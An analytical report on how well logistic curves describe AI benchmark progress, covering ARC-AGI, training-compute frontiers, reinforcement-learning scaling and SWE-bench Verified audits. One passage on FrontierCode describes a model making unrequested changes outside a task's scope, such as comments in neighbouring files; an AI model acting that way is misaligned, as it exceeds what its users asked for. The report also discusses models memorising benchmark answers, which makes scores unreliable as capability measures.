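ARC-AGI-2 has the best series of dated scores among the newer tests. Its visual puzzles require a model to work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. If its scores followed a logistic curve from 0% to 100%, their logits would rise in a straight line over time.

ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the test, listed Claude Opus 4.5 as the best commercial model in December 2025. The score for Gemini 3 Deep Think comes from IntuitionLabs, and the model's other published results date from 12 February 2026. The GPT-5.5 score comes from There's AI For That's *ARC-AGI-2*, and the scores from June onwards come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

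| Date | Model | Score | Logit | Logits per year since the last row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | −0.51 | |
| 12 February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | 1.70 | 11.7 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | 1.73 | 0.2 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | 2.11 | 2.9 |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 2.51 | 4.9 |
| 2 September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 2.94 | 2.9 |
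| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 3.13 | 0.9 |

The line is far from straight, since the record rose by 2.2 logits in ten weeks and then by only 1.4 in the following nine months. A logistic curve would fit poorly even without Gemini 3 Deep Think, which spends unusually long on each puzzle. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 83.3% in March, so the record would still have jumped during the winter and slowed sharply afterwards.

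The scores are closest to a straight line from June to September. Extending that line gives a forecast of 97.6% for 17 November, but the actual score was 95.8%. Scores near the top move in steps of about 0.8 points (94.2%, 95.0%, 95.8%), which suggests that each step is one puzzle. If so, the forecast was about two puzzles too high, a difference too small to distinguish a ceiling below 100% from bad luck.

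Part of the winter jump may come from familiarity with the format. Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned ARC or colours. ARC Prize concluded that models had been trained on a lot of ARC data, and that the public and private puzzles were similar enough for this training to improve scores by an unknown amount.

The record also depends on whether it includes systems built around a model. In December 2025, the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% by having it repeatedly check and revise its answers, which increased the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $30. IntuitionLabs lists a later system of this kind at 97.9%, higher than any model in ARC Prize's table. Including such systems would make the curve start to flatten months earlier.

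### A flat record beside a steep one

Scores on the older ARC-AGI-1 have reached a firm ceiling, which is visible without fitting a curve. Claude Fable 5 scored 98.5% in June 2026. By 20 November, nine more entries in ARC Prize's table, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had exactly the same score, and no entry scored higher. The most likely explanation is that the few remaining puzzles are faulty or extremely hard.

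Over the same months, the record on ARC-AGI-2 rose by 6.6 points and the record on ARC-AGI-3 went from below 1% to 100%, although progress on ARC-AGI-1 appeared to stop in June. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with small games whose rules a model must discover by playing, and its score also depends on how efficiently the model acts compared with people. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 reached 7.78% on 9 July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July, GPT-6 reached 99.95% on 2 September, and GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November.

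Much of the latest jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores came from the test setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets it keep only the notes it chooses to write. With OpenAI's own connection, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next, it scored 99.9% and cost less to run. A logistic curve through GPT-5.5's score, dated to its April release, and Claude Opus 5's July score would have predicted 76% for 2 September, which is 13 points above the score with the standard software and 24 points below the score with OpenAI's connection.

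## Scores against training compute

Release date is a proxy for several things that raise scores, such as more training compute, better methods and better data, and the mix can change from year to year. Training compute is one of these causes, and it also distinguishes large models from small ones released in the same month.

Plotting scores against training compute instead of time can change the order of the models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* explains that OpenAI had used roughly 100 times more training compute for each whole-number generation of GPT, but used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. GPT-5 is therefore to the right of GPT-4.5 on a chart of scores against time, but to the left of it on a chart against compute.

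Analysts usually estimate training compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and D is the number of tokens, or word pieces, in the training text. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Compute varies so widely between models that the curves use its logarithm, so each step of 1 on the horizontal axis is a tenfold increase.

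### Compute or the calendar?

David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) was an early attempt to predict scores from compute, using BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Owen could predict the aggregate score but not scores on individual tasks. Differences in difficulty between tasks could explain this, since an average over many tasks rises more gradually than the score on any one.

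Developers often train a small model on more text than is efficient for training compute, because a small model is cheaper to run. Owen also adjusted for this, replacing the actual training compute with the smallest amount that should produce a model equally good at predicting text.

Pimpale and colleagues used these adjusted figures to compare compute with release dates as predictors of benchmark scores. They divided 38 models into four groups by release date, fitted sigmoids to the earlier groups and predicted the next group's scores on six benchmarks. Across all the models, the root-mean-square error was 10.2 percentage points with compute and 14.6 with release dates.

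For frontier models, the comparison depended on the method. The researchers fitted a sigmoid directly, and they also tried predicting a general measure of capability and then converting it to a benchmark score. The two measures they used were Elo, a rating based on users' votes between pairs of answers, and the first principal component, a weighted combination of scores on several benchmarks.

| Method, frontier models only | Error using compute | Error using release date |
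|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid fitted directly | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Through Elo | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Through the first principal component | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

Release date predicts scores poorly across all models because small and large models are released at the same time. It does better at the frontier, probably because it also reflects improvements in training methods, which compute doesn't measure. But there were few frontier models to test, and some test periods lasted only two months. So compute is the better axis for comparing models of different sizes, but it isn't clearly better for forecasting record scores.

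### A boundary instead of an average

Models with the same training compute can have very different scores, partly because of post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated how high a score developers can attain with a given amount of pre-training compute, instead of the average score. Their curve is

q(z) = y₀ + L · σ(a + βz)

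where z is the base-10 logarithm of compute, y₀ is the floor, y₀ + L is the ceiling and σ is the logistic function. They required β to be zero or positive, so the curve can be flat but can't fall.

The curve is meant to have 98% of models on or below it at each level of compute. It is fitted with pinball loss, which adds 0.98 to the penalty for a model one point above the curve and 0.02 for a model one point below it. The curve therefore lies near the top of the data.

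Frontier records tend to rise with the number of attempts. Fitting the 98th percentile avoids this problem and limits the influence of suspicious results. One modified version of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, while the next-best version scored 36%. The higher-scoring version has "Benchmaxx" in its name, but Zhang and colleagues did not investigate how it got the score.

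Most of the data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran the same tests on thousands of models with downloadable weights. Zhang and colleagues tested more than 2,000 others, released up to March 2026. The six benchmarks were BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MATH Level 5 (the hardest problems in MATH), IFEval (following precise instructions) and MUSR (reasoning through long stories). At 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimated attainable score was 83% on IFEval, 54% on MATH Level 5 and 42% on GPQA.

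### Tests on later models

The researchers divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They compared the sigmoid with a constant that ignores compute, a step function with one level per range of compute, and a spline curve that can bend in several places but never falls. They fitted each one to the models from one period and tested it on those from the next.

| Curve | Calibration error on later models | Average pinball loss on later models |
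|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.6 points | 0.00623 |
| Step function | 2.8 points | 0.00500 |
| Spline | 2.4 points | 0.00492 |
| Sigmoid | 2.2 points | 0.00493 |

The calibration error is the gap between the intended 98% and the share of later models that fell on or below the curve. It stayed within 2 percentage points on four benchmarks (BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR).

That is less impressive than it sounds, because a curve that is too high can't have an error of more than 2 points. A boundary of 100% at every level of compute would have all the models on or below it, so its error would be exactly 2 points, slightly better than the sigmoid's average. Such a boundary would be useless, and the pinball loss would penalize it. The loss for a model scoring 40% would be 0.012, more than twice the sigmoid's average loss.

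Pinball loss is therefore the better guide to the shape of the curve. The sigmoid's loss is 21% lower than the constant's, so compute clearly helps predict the boundary. But the sigmoid's loss is only 1.4% lower than the step function's and practically the same as the spline's. The data support a boundary that rises with compute, and a sigmoid is a simple way to draw it, but they give little reason to think the boundary is specifically logistic.

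The tests also covered only levels of compute that appeared in both periods. They show that a curve fitted in one quarter mostly still fits the next quarter's scores, but not that it can predict the score of a model with ten times more compute, which is the kind of forecast where a sigmoid's ceiling matters most.

As a further check, the old boundary still lay above the scores of nearly all the additional models, with the main exceptions on MATH Level 5. This is good evidence that the boundary was not too low, but it can't show whether it was too high.

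### Mathematics keeps moving

The earliest boundary allowed for 2% of models to score above it. A larger share of later models did so on MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval. Developers had found ways to get higher scores from the same pre-training compute. Most of the later improvement on MATH Level 5 was among the models with the most compute.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters. Between the earliest and latest dates in their data, it rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of this rise could come from more compute, because developers can train a model of the same size on more text. But post-training clearly matters more for mathematics. The raw pre-trained models were far below the boundary on MATH Level 5 but already close to it on MMLU-Pro.

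Even where a sigmoid fits well at any one time, its position can change over time. If later models are both larger and better trained, a single curve fitted to all of them will overstate the effect of compute by including some of the benefit of better training.

An older version of the leaderboard shows that extra compute helps little once a benchmark is nearly saturated. By the third of the leaderboard's four periods, more compute clearly raised scores only on MMLU, with little or no gain on the other five tests, including GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of gain to the age of the tests or to leaked questions.

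### Frontier models

The leaderboard covers few frontier models. Its commonly used base models have at most 72 billion parameters, and the best closed models are missing. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated their fits on public results for frontier models.

On GPQA Diamond, attainable scores rose clearly with compute, and the sigmoid looked much like the spline. This is the best support in their work for an S-curve in compute at the frontier, but it only compares two fitted curves and doesn't test a forecast on later models.

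They found no gain from more compute on MATH Level 5 or on a mock version of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. A sigmoid can fit flat data if β is set to zero, but the fit then gives no information about how compute affects scores.

One likely reason is that pre-training compute leaves out much of what makes recent models good at mathematics. Reasoning models go through extensive reinforcement learning, in which they attempt problems and are rewarded for successful attempts. They also use more compute when answering. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that increasing this compute raised scores on all seven benchmarks tested. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, substantial gains remained beyond the compute budgets typical of published results. A model can therefore have several scores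 for the same training compute.

The results look different without reasoning models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 conventional models from late 2022 to early 2025. It fitted a straight line to the logits of MMLU-Pro scores, corrected for guessing, against the logarithm of compute, adjusting for developer and release period. Ten times as much compute added 0.79 logits, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. At that rate, going from 10% to 90% takes about 370,000 times as much compute.

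When they repeated the analysis on MATH Level 5, compute was still the main source of frontier performance, at 73% to 75%. When they added ten reasoning models to their main data, frontier progress depended less on compute. So the curves of Zhang and colleagues are probably flat because differences in reasoning training hid the effect of compute, not because compute is useless for mathematics.

Training compute also predicts the scores of individual models poorly. In the main analysis, it explained only 32% of the variation in scores. Developers and release periods explained some of the rest, but 47% remained specific to each model. Even after accounting for developer and period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. On MATH Level 5, it would need 186 times as much.

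The slope wasn't constant either. Among the major developers' models, ten times more compute added 1.10 logits in the smaller half and only 0.47 in the larger half. A logistic curve from 0% to 100% should have the same slope in logits throughout. The difference could reflect a ceiling below 100%, or less accurate compute figures for the largest models.

### The missing compute figures

Few developers of frontier models reveal how much compute they use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training durations for several of their most compute-intensive systems. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* lists training compute among the subjects companies are most secretive about.

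Few of the largest models have precise estimates of training compute. A mid-2025 list by Epoch AI has 33 models that probably used at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI rates the compute estimates for nine of them as high-precision, and none of those nine comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It rates the other 24 as low-precision or speculative, and gives no figure for eight of them.

Some of the estimates are also unsuitable for testing a sigmoid. When a developer discloses too little to estimate training compute directly, Epoch AI may infer it from benchmark scores. It fits a sigmoid of score against compute for each benchmark, using models with known compute, and finds the compute that matches the new model's score. Plotting scores against these estimates is therefore partly circular, like plotting them against the ECI. In tests on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor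 of 2.2 on average.

Estimates from other sources can differ by far more. For GPT-4.5, Mertens and colleagues used a figure of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which is about 62 times Epoch AI's low-precision estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This matters for the main finding of Mertens and colleagues, that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. They compared Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5, which scored 2.5 logits higher. By their figures, the extra compute added 2.9 logits, more than the whole gain. With Epoch AI's compute figure for GPT-4.5 and the same slope, it would have added only 1.5. Llama 2 70B is an odd starting point for the frontier, because GPT-4 was already available and had used about 26 times more compute by Epoch AI's estimate. Compute remained the largest factor when the researchers repeated their analysis without the models from LifeArchitect.ai,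 but this also removed many of the frontier models.

The same uncertainty affects the flat mathematics curves. Zhang and colleagues credit Epoch AI for the data in the text, but credit Artificial Analysis and LifeArchitect.ai in the figure caption. Random errors in the compute values tend to flatten a fitted curve. In an ordinary straight-line fit, if the errors vary as much as the true values do, the estimated slope will be about half the true one.

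There is therefore reasonable evidence that attainable scores follow an S-curve in the logarithm of compute for conventional open models, over the range of compute already tried. For frontier models, the evidence comes mainly from GPQA Diamond and depends on uncertain compute figures. The mathematics results are evidence against predicting scores from pre-training compute alone, but they can't show whether scores would follow an S-curve if plotted against all the compute used in training and answering.

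### A test for leaked AIME questions

High mathematics scores could also come from models that had seen the questions. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of this on the 2025 AIME, using the older MATH-500 for comparison. If scores on both tests are sigmoids in compute, from 0% to 100%, their logits should lie on a straight line when plotted against each other:

logit(AIME score) = α + β · logit(MATH-500 score) + γ · (1 for models released after the 2025 AIME, otherwise 0)

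Every model in the sample came out after MATH-500, so any of them could have trained on its questions. Only models released after 6 February 2025 could have trained on the 2025 AIME questions. If they did, their AIME scores should be unusually high for their MATH-500 scores, and γ should be positive.

Across 90 models with overlapping MATH-500 scores, γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). This is not clear evidence of widespread leakage, though Zhang and colleagues note that a modest effect is still possible. Even a significant result would have been hard to interpret, since later models may simply have become better at the harder problems.

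The regression needs no compute figures and would work just as well if both scores were logistic functions of some other measure of ability. It can therefore be used even though the flat frontier curves seem to undermine the premise that AIME scores rise with compute. It is better seen as a test that assumes a sigmoid than as evidence for one.

### Sigmoids within a training run

Researchers can measure compute exactly when they do the training themselves. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on reinforcement learning, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model solving mathematics problems. As training progressed, they measured the model's success rate on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. They fitted

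R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which half the gain has arrived and B sets the steepness. This is the usual logistic curve with ln C in place of time, because (C_mid/C)^B equals exp(−B(ln C − ln C_mid)).

Studies of pre-training usually use a power law, which here would be R(C) = A − D/C^B. Khatri and colleagues preferred the sigmoid for several reasons. A success rate has a minimum and a maximum, but the power law falls without limit as compute approaches zero. Fitting the power law therefore requires discarding early measurements, and a reinforcement learning run has few to spare. At high compute the two formulas are almost identical, so the choice between them matters little there.

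The sigmoid also gave steadier estimates. In the longest run, which lasted 100,000 GPU-hours, success levelled off near 65%.

| Part of the run used for the fit | Ceiling from the power law | Ceiling from the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours | 100% | 64.5% |
| 5,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours | 74% | 64.5% |

The comparison slightly favours the sigmoid, because the researchers searched for its ceiling only between 45% and 80%. But the estimated ceiling is far from either limit, so the restriction probably made little difference.

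The forecast for the second half of the run was accurate but fairly easy. The published values of B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours imply that the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. That difference adds at most about 3 percentage points to the score, while estimates of the ceiling varied by up to 1.5 points between repeated runs. The test shows only that a sigmoid can locate a ceiling once the curve has mostly flattened.

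### From one run to many models

A smooth sigmoid within one training run doesn't imply a sigmoid across models, because the formula applies to a fixed model with fixed training data. Developers change both between releases, and Khatri and colleagues found that these changes can move the ceiling. Their standard recipe had a ceiling of 61% on the 8-billion-parameter model. Allowing longer answers and training on larger batches of problems each raised it to 64.5%. A larger model had a ceiling of 71%. In an earlier version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

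Suppose a company releases four models, each with ten times the training compute of the one before, and improves its methods each time. During each training run, the model's score follows a sigmoid and levels off near its own ceiling, at 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. The four final scores form a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Someone who saw only the first run could correctly predict that it would level off near 50%, but would underestimate the next model by about 10 percentage points if they assumed it had the same ceiling.

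A sigmoid fitted to a training run may not describe that run's scores on a public benchmark. Khatri and colleagues fitted their sigmoids to scores on problems from the same collection as the training problems. In runs with small batches, those scores kept rising after scores on outside benchmarks had stalled.

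## Software engineering benchmarks

The frontier record on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real bug fixes in Python projects, rose from 45.2% in August 2024, when OpenAI released the benchmark, to 95.5% in June 2026. During that time, it rose 13 points in a single step after more than four months at 80.9%, a pause that had looked like the flat top of an S-curve.

### From 50% to 95% in under two years

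The table starts with the October 2024 record of 50.0%, which comes from Pimpale and colleagues, and lists some later high scores. The next two scores come from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), and the last two come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

| Date | System | Record | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
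| 28 October 2024 | Solver | 50.0% | 50% |
| Late 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Aide's scaffold | 62.2% | 57% |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% | 80% |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 87% |
| 23 February 2026 | No new record | 80.9% | 91% |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 93% |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 94% |

The last column follows a logistic curve with limits of 0% and 100%, starting at 50% in October 2024. The odds of solving a task multiply by 5.8 each year, a rate that *From BERT to Frontier Agents* estimated from SWE-bench Verified scores, so the curve isn't a forecast. It ends within about a percentage point of the 2026 records, but it was 10 points too high in February. A logistic curve therefore roughly describes the overall rise in scores, but it fits the upper part poorly.

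A forecaster who estimated the ceiling from the scores would have been further off. A logistic curve with a floor of 0% passes exactly through the October 2024, August 2025 and February 2026 rows if its ceiling is about 84%. Dating the 80.9% score to November 2025 instead raises the ceiling to about 92%, but ignores the three months without a new record. Claude Mythos Preview scored above both ceilings. On HumanEval, another programming test, the fitted ceiling of 104% was too high, since scores cannot exceed 100%.

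The scores also come from different test setups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks with Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold, so Aide's scaffold nearly doubled its score. The number of tasks varied too. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, because some tasks did not run reliably on their systems. If the 23 missing tasks counted as failures, GPT-5's score would fall from 74.9% to about 71%. Anthropic's later scores cover all 500 tasks.

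Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, no longer includes SWE-benchVerified, though it reports three other versions of the benchmark. The series of Verified scores therefore effectively ends at 95.5%.

### OpenAI's audit of the hard tasks

During the pause, OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. A second team checked every problem the engineers reported.

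The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required details of the code that a correct fix didn't need. One task is to change Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function called get_annotation, but the task description doesn't include that name, so a working solution that uses another name fails immediately.

In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One of these came from a change to SymPy that fixed three problems. The description covered only one of them, but the tests covered all three. The other seven had various other faults. All 82 had passed the original screening in 2024, when three developers reviewed each task.

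The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If all of them were impossible and the rest were sound, the ceiling would be 83.6%, almost exactly the ceiling of the curve fitted to the February data. The record score passed both of these independent estimates six weeks later.

Claude Mythos 5 fails about 22 tasks on average. Even if all of these are among the 82 faulty tasks, the model still passes about 60 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible. Its score is also slightly above the ceiling implied by Epoch AI's earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of tasks have errors.

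A model can pass a faulty test in several ways. The task may be very hard but still possible, which OpenAI's description allows for. The model may guess the missing requirement, for instance by following the naming conventions of the surrounding code. Or it may have seen the original fix during training.

### Signs that models had seen the answers

OpenAI first suspected leakage when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new parameter in the web framework Django, called edit_only, that the task description does not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that this parameter might have been added around version 4.1 or 4.2, and Django added it in version 4.1.

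In this example, the model may have remembered Django's public release notes rather than the benchmark's solution, and a programmer who knew Django well might have done the same. Either kind of memory helps a model pass a test that the task description does not prepare it for, but neither would help with a new bug in a private project.

OpenAI looked for leakage more widely by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had access to the task and its solution, and had 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce what it had memorized. One AI judge rated how much task-specific information that model produced. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself.

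All three models could reproduce details of some tasks. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition that developers had added to Django's login code. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and the corrected line of code when given only the task's ID.

This shows that leakage occurred in models from three companies, but not how much it raised their scores. OpenAI published examples instead of the share of tasks that each model had memorised, and a model that can reproduce a fix when prompted for it may not use it when working normally. Anthropic screens its SWE-bench results for memorised solutions. When it released Claude Mythos Preview, it argued that memorisation did not explain the improvement.

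A model can also find the answer during the test, because a project's code history may contain the later human fix. To prevent this, Epoch AI deletes any history dated after each problem report and blocks internet access.

### One score, several causes

Using the audit's count, the score on SWE-bench Verified is approximately

score = 0.836 × a + 0.164 × g

where a is the share of sound tasks that a model solves and g is the share of faulty tasks that it passes. Ability largely determines a. Lucky guesses, persistence and leaked solutions can all raise g.

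If Claude Mythos 5 solves every sound task, its score of 95.5% means it also passes about 73% of the faulty ones. The explanation for its 14.6-point gain over Claude Opus 4.5 then depends heavily on how many faulty tasks the earlier model passed.

| Faulty tasks passed by Claude Opus 4.5 | Sound tasks it solved | Later gain from sound tasks | Later gain from faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 82 | 97% | 2.7 points | 11.9 points |
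| 31 of 82 | 89% | 8.9 points | 5.7 points |
| 60 of 82 | 83% | 14.6 points | 0 points |

In the top row, coding ability on properly tested problems had almost reached its limit by November 2025, and most of the later jump came from faulty tasks. The middle row uses the number of near-impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved. In the bottom row, the whole jump came from better coding. The total scores are the same in all three rows, so fitting a curve to them cannot show which explanation is correct.

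Leakage can also increase over time, because models trained on more recent data have had more chances to see the tasks, the solutions and discussions of both. If this steadily raises g, the increase will look like growing ability in a fitted logistic curve. Faulty tests flatten the curve and leakage raises it, so the fitted ceiling may not match either the share of sound tasks or the limit of what models can do.

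### A forecast from early 2025

Pimpale and colleagues published their forecast in early 2025, when the record was a little above 60%. They first fitted a straight line from release date to Elo, the rating based on users' votes, using only frontier models. Then they fitted a sigmoid from Elo to each benchmark score, using all the models they had:

Elo = c × date + d

score = σ(e × Elo + f)

Together, the two formulas still give a logistic curve in time, with a growth rate of c × e. This method has the advantage of estimating the pace of progress and the benchmark's response separately, and results from weaker models can help with the second estimate.

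This route had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points for frontier models in the backtest on 38 models. It was slightly less accurate than the best route, but the researchers chose it because nearly all frontier models had an Elo rating. The backtest was limited evidence that the forecast would work, because it used short test periods and no agentic benchmarks, while the forecast was about agents and extended almost a year ahead.

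The researchers applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (a set of cybersecurity tasks) and RE-Bench (a test of research engineering in machine learning). They made two kinds of forecast. One used 17 models in their simple scaffold, which had a command line, a Python tool, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. The other added the best public results from any scaffold. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches the expert baseline, and the researchers set the ceiling at 1.67.

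| Benchmark | January 2026, simple scaffold | January 2026, best scaffolds | Date of reaching the target (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.0 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench assume the best scaffolds. METR's scores for RE-Bench came from runs with little tuning.

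At the start of 2026, the SWE-bench Verified record was 80.9%, so the forecast of 87% was 6 points too high, a smaller error than was typical in the backtest. The forecast date for 90% was even closer, as Claude Mythos Preview passed that score on 7 April. But the record had fallen behind the forecast and stopped rising before it caught up in one jump, so the date was accurate partly by luck.

The forecast of 54% for frontier models with simple scaffolds was too low. GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025, scored 59.9% on a leaderboard where models have only a command line. That scaffold is not identical to the researchers' own, but frontier models should do considerably better than a small one. The researchers had warned that they might underestimate progress because their method left out reasoning models, which use more compute when answering.

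These results don't test the Cybench and RE-Bench forecasts. That would require scores from January 2026 with similar scaffolds, since the 33-point gap between the two SWE-bench forecasts shows how much the scaffold can matter. The RE-Bench forecast would be hard to prove wrong because it is based on eight models and its interval for reaching the expert baseline is almost eight years long.

### A tie that did not last

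Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, collected scores for 34 models from 10 developers. By March 2026, the top five coding models were within 1.3 percentage points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, a gap of six or seven tasks out of 500. Their scores on GPQA Diamond, a science test, differed by 9.1 points.

The size of the GPQA Diamond gap depends on which models count as the top five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 1.3 points behind Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, but it scored only 74.1% on GPQA Diamond in Amin's table, compared with 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Including both Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would widen the gap to about 20 points. Most of the scores also came from the models' developers. Still, models that were nearly tied on SWE-bench Verified clearly differed on GPQA Diamond.

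Amin concluded that SWE-bench Verified was losing its power to separate the best models. The index of Akhtar and colleagues would have led to the same conclusion, since a gap of 1.3 points at this level produces a value of 0.99 out of 1. But the study, published in May, used data that ended in March, and the tie had already ended. By June, the five best scores in Amin's and Anthropic's lists ranged from 87.6% to 95.5%.

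Amin also predicted that the top five would be within 2 points of each other by December 2026, and said a gap of more than 5 points would count as a failure. The gap in the June scores was 7.9 points. The prediction may never be properly tested, because developers have mostly stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

As on GPQA Diamond earlier, the top scores had bunched together below the benchmark's ceiling.

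### Lower scores on harder tests

OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks usually require larger changes across several files. OpenAI found leaks in this test too, but they were rarer, and no model could reproduce a complete solution. FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, is even harder. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks, basing them on real changes to those projects. A solution must pass hidden tests and other essential checks, and the overall score also reflects code quality.

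Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 both have scores on all of these benchmarks, so comparing them shows how the same model improvement affects scores on tests of different difficulty. The table uses pass rates for FrontierCode, including its harder Diamond subset.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Gain in points | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88.6% | 95.0% | 6.4 | 0.89 |
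| SWE-bench Pro | 69.2% | 80.0% | 10.8 | 0.58 |
| FrontierCode Main | 37.3% | 48.8% | 11.5 | 0.47 |
| FrontierCode Diamond | 14.5% | 30.2% | 15.7 | 0.94 |

The gain in points is smallest on SWE-bench Verified and largest on FrontierCode Diamond. This pattern disappears in logits, which adjust for the limited room for improvement near 100%. The small gain on SWE-bench Verified was therefore not a sign that progress in coding was ending, nor is the large gain on Diamond a sign that it is accelerating.

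Progress on SWE-bench Pro may already be slowing near 80%, as it did on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic's best score was 77.8% with Claude Mythos Preview in April, 80.3% with Claude Mythos 5 in June and 81.2% with Claude Fable 5.1 in September. The slowdown on SWE-bench Verified was temporary, so this one may be too. *How good is Mythos?* estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was roughly three months ahead of the trend on SWE-bench Pro, compared with a month or two on many other benchmarks, but raised the possibility that the model had memorised some answers. If so, its score was slightly inflated, which would make the later gains look smaller.

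New benchmarks can have the same faults as older ones. DeepSWE has 113 tasks that its designers wrote from scratch to avoid leaks, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 67.4% on it. When Anthropic reviewed the failures, it found that the hidden tests had rejected some valid solutions because they differed from a single reference solution. Anthropic has an interest in finding such cases, but OpenAI found the same kind of fault in SWE-bench Verified.

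FrontierCode also penalises changes outside the scope of a task, even helpful ones, because a maintainer might not want to merge them. When Claude Fable 5.1 spent more effort on each task, it met more of the criteria for correct code, but its score fell once the effort went above medium because it had started to add small extras, such as a comment in a neighbouring file. Scores on FrontierCode could therefore flatten because models make changes outside the task, even while their ability to fix the code keeps improving.

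FrontierCode's version changes make it difficult to build a long record of scores. At the same effort level, Claude Fable 5 scored 46.3% on the Main set in June and 53.5% on version 1.1 of that set, a 7-point rise with no change in the model. In October 2026, Cognition launched version 2.0, which grades code on whether a project's maintainer would merge it. The best score in Anthropic's November comparison was 49.1%, by Claude Fable 5.2.

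On a single chart of these results, coding scores would reach 95% in June and fall to 49% in November because the November test was harder and graded more strictly.

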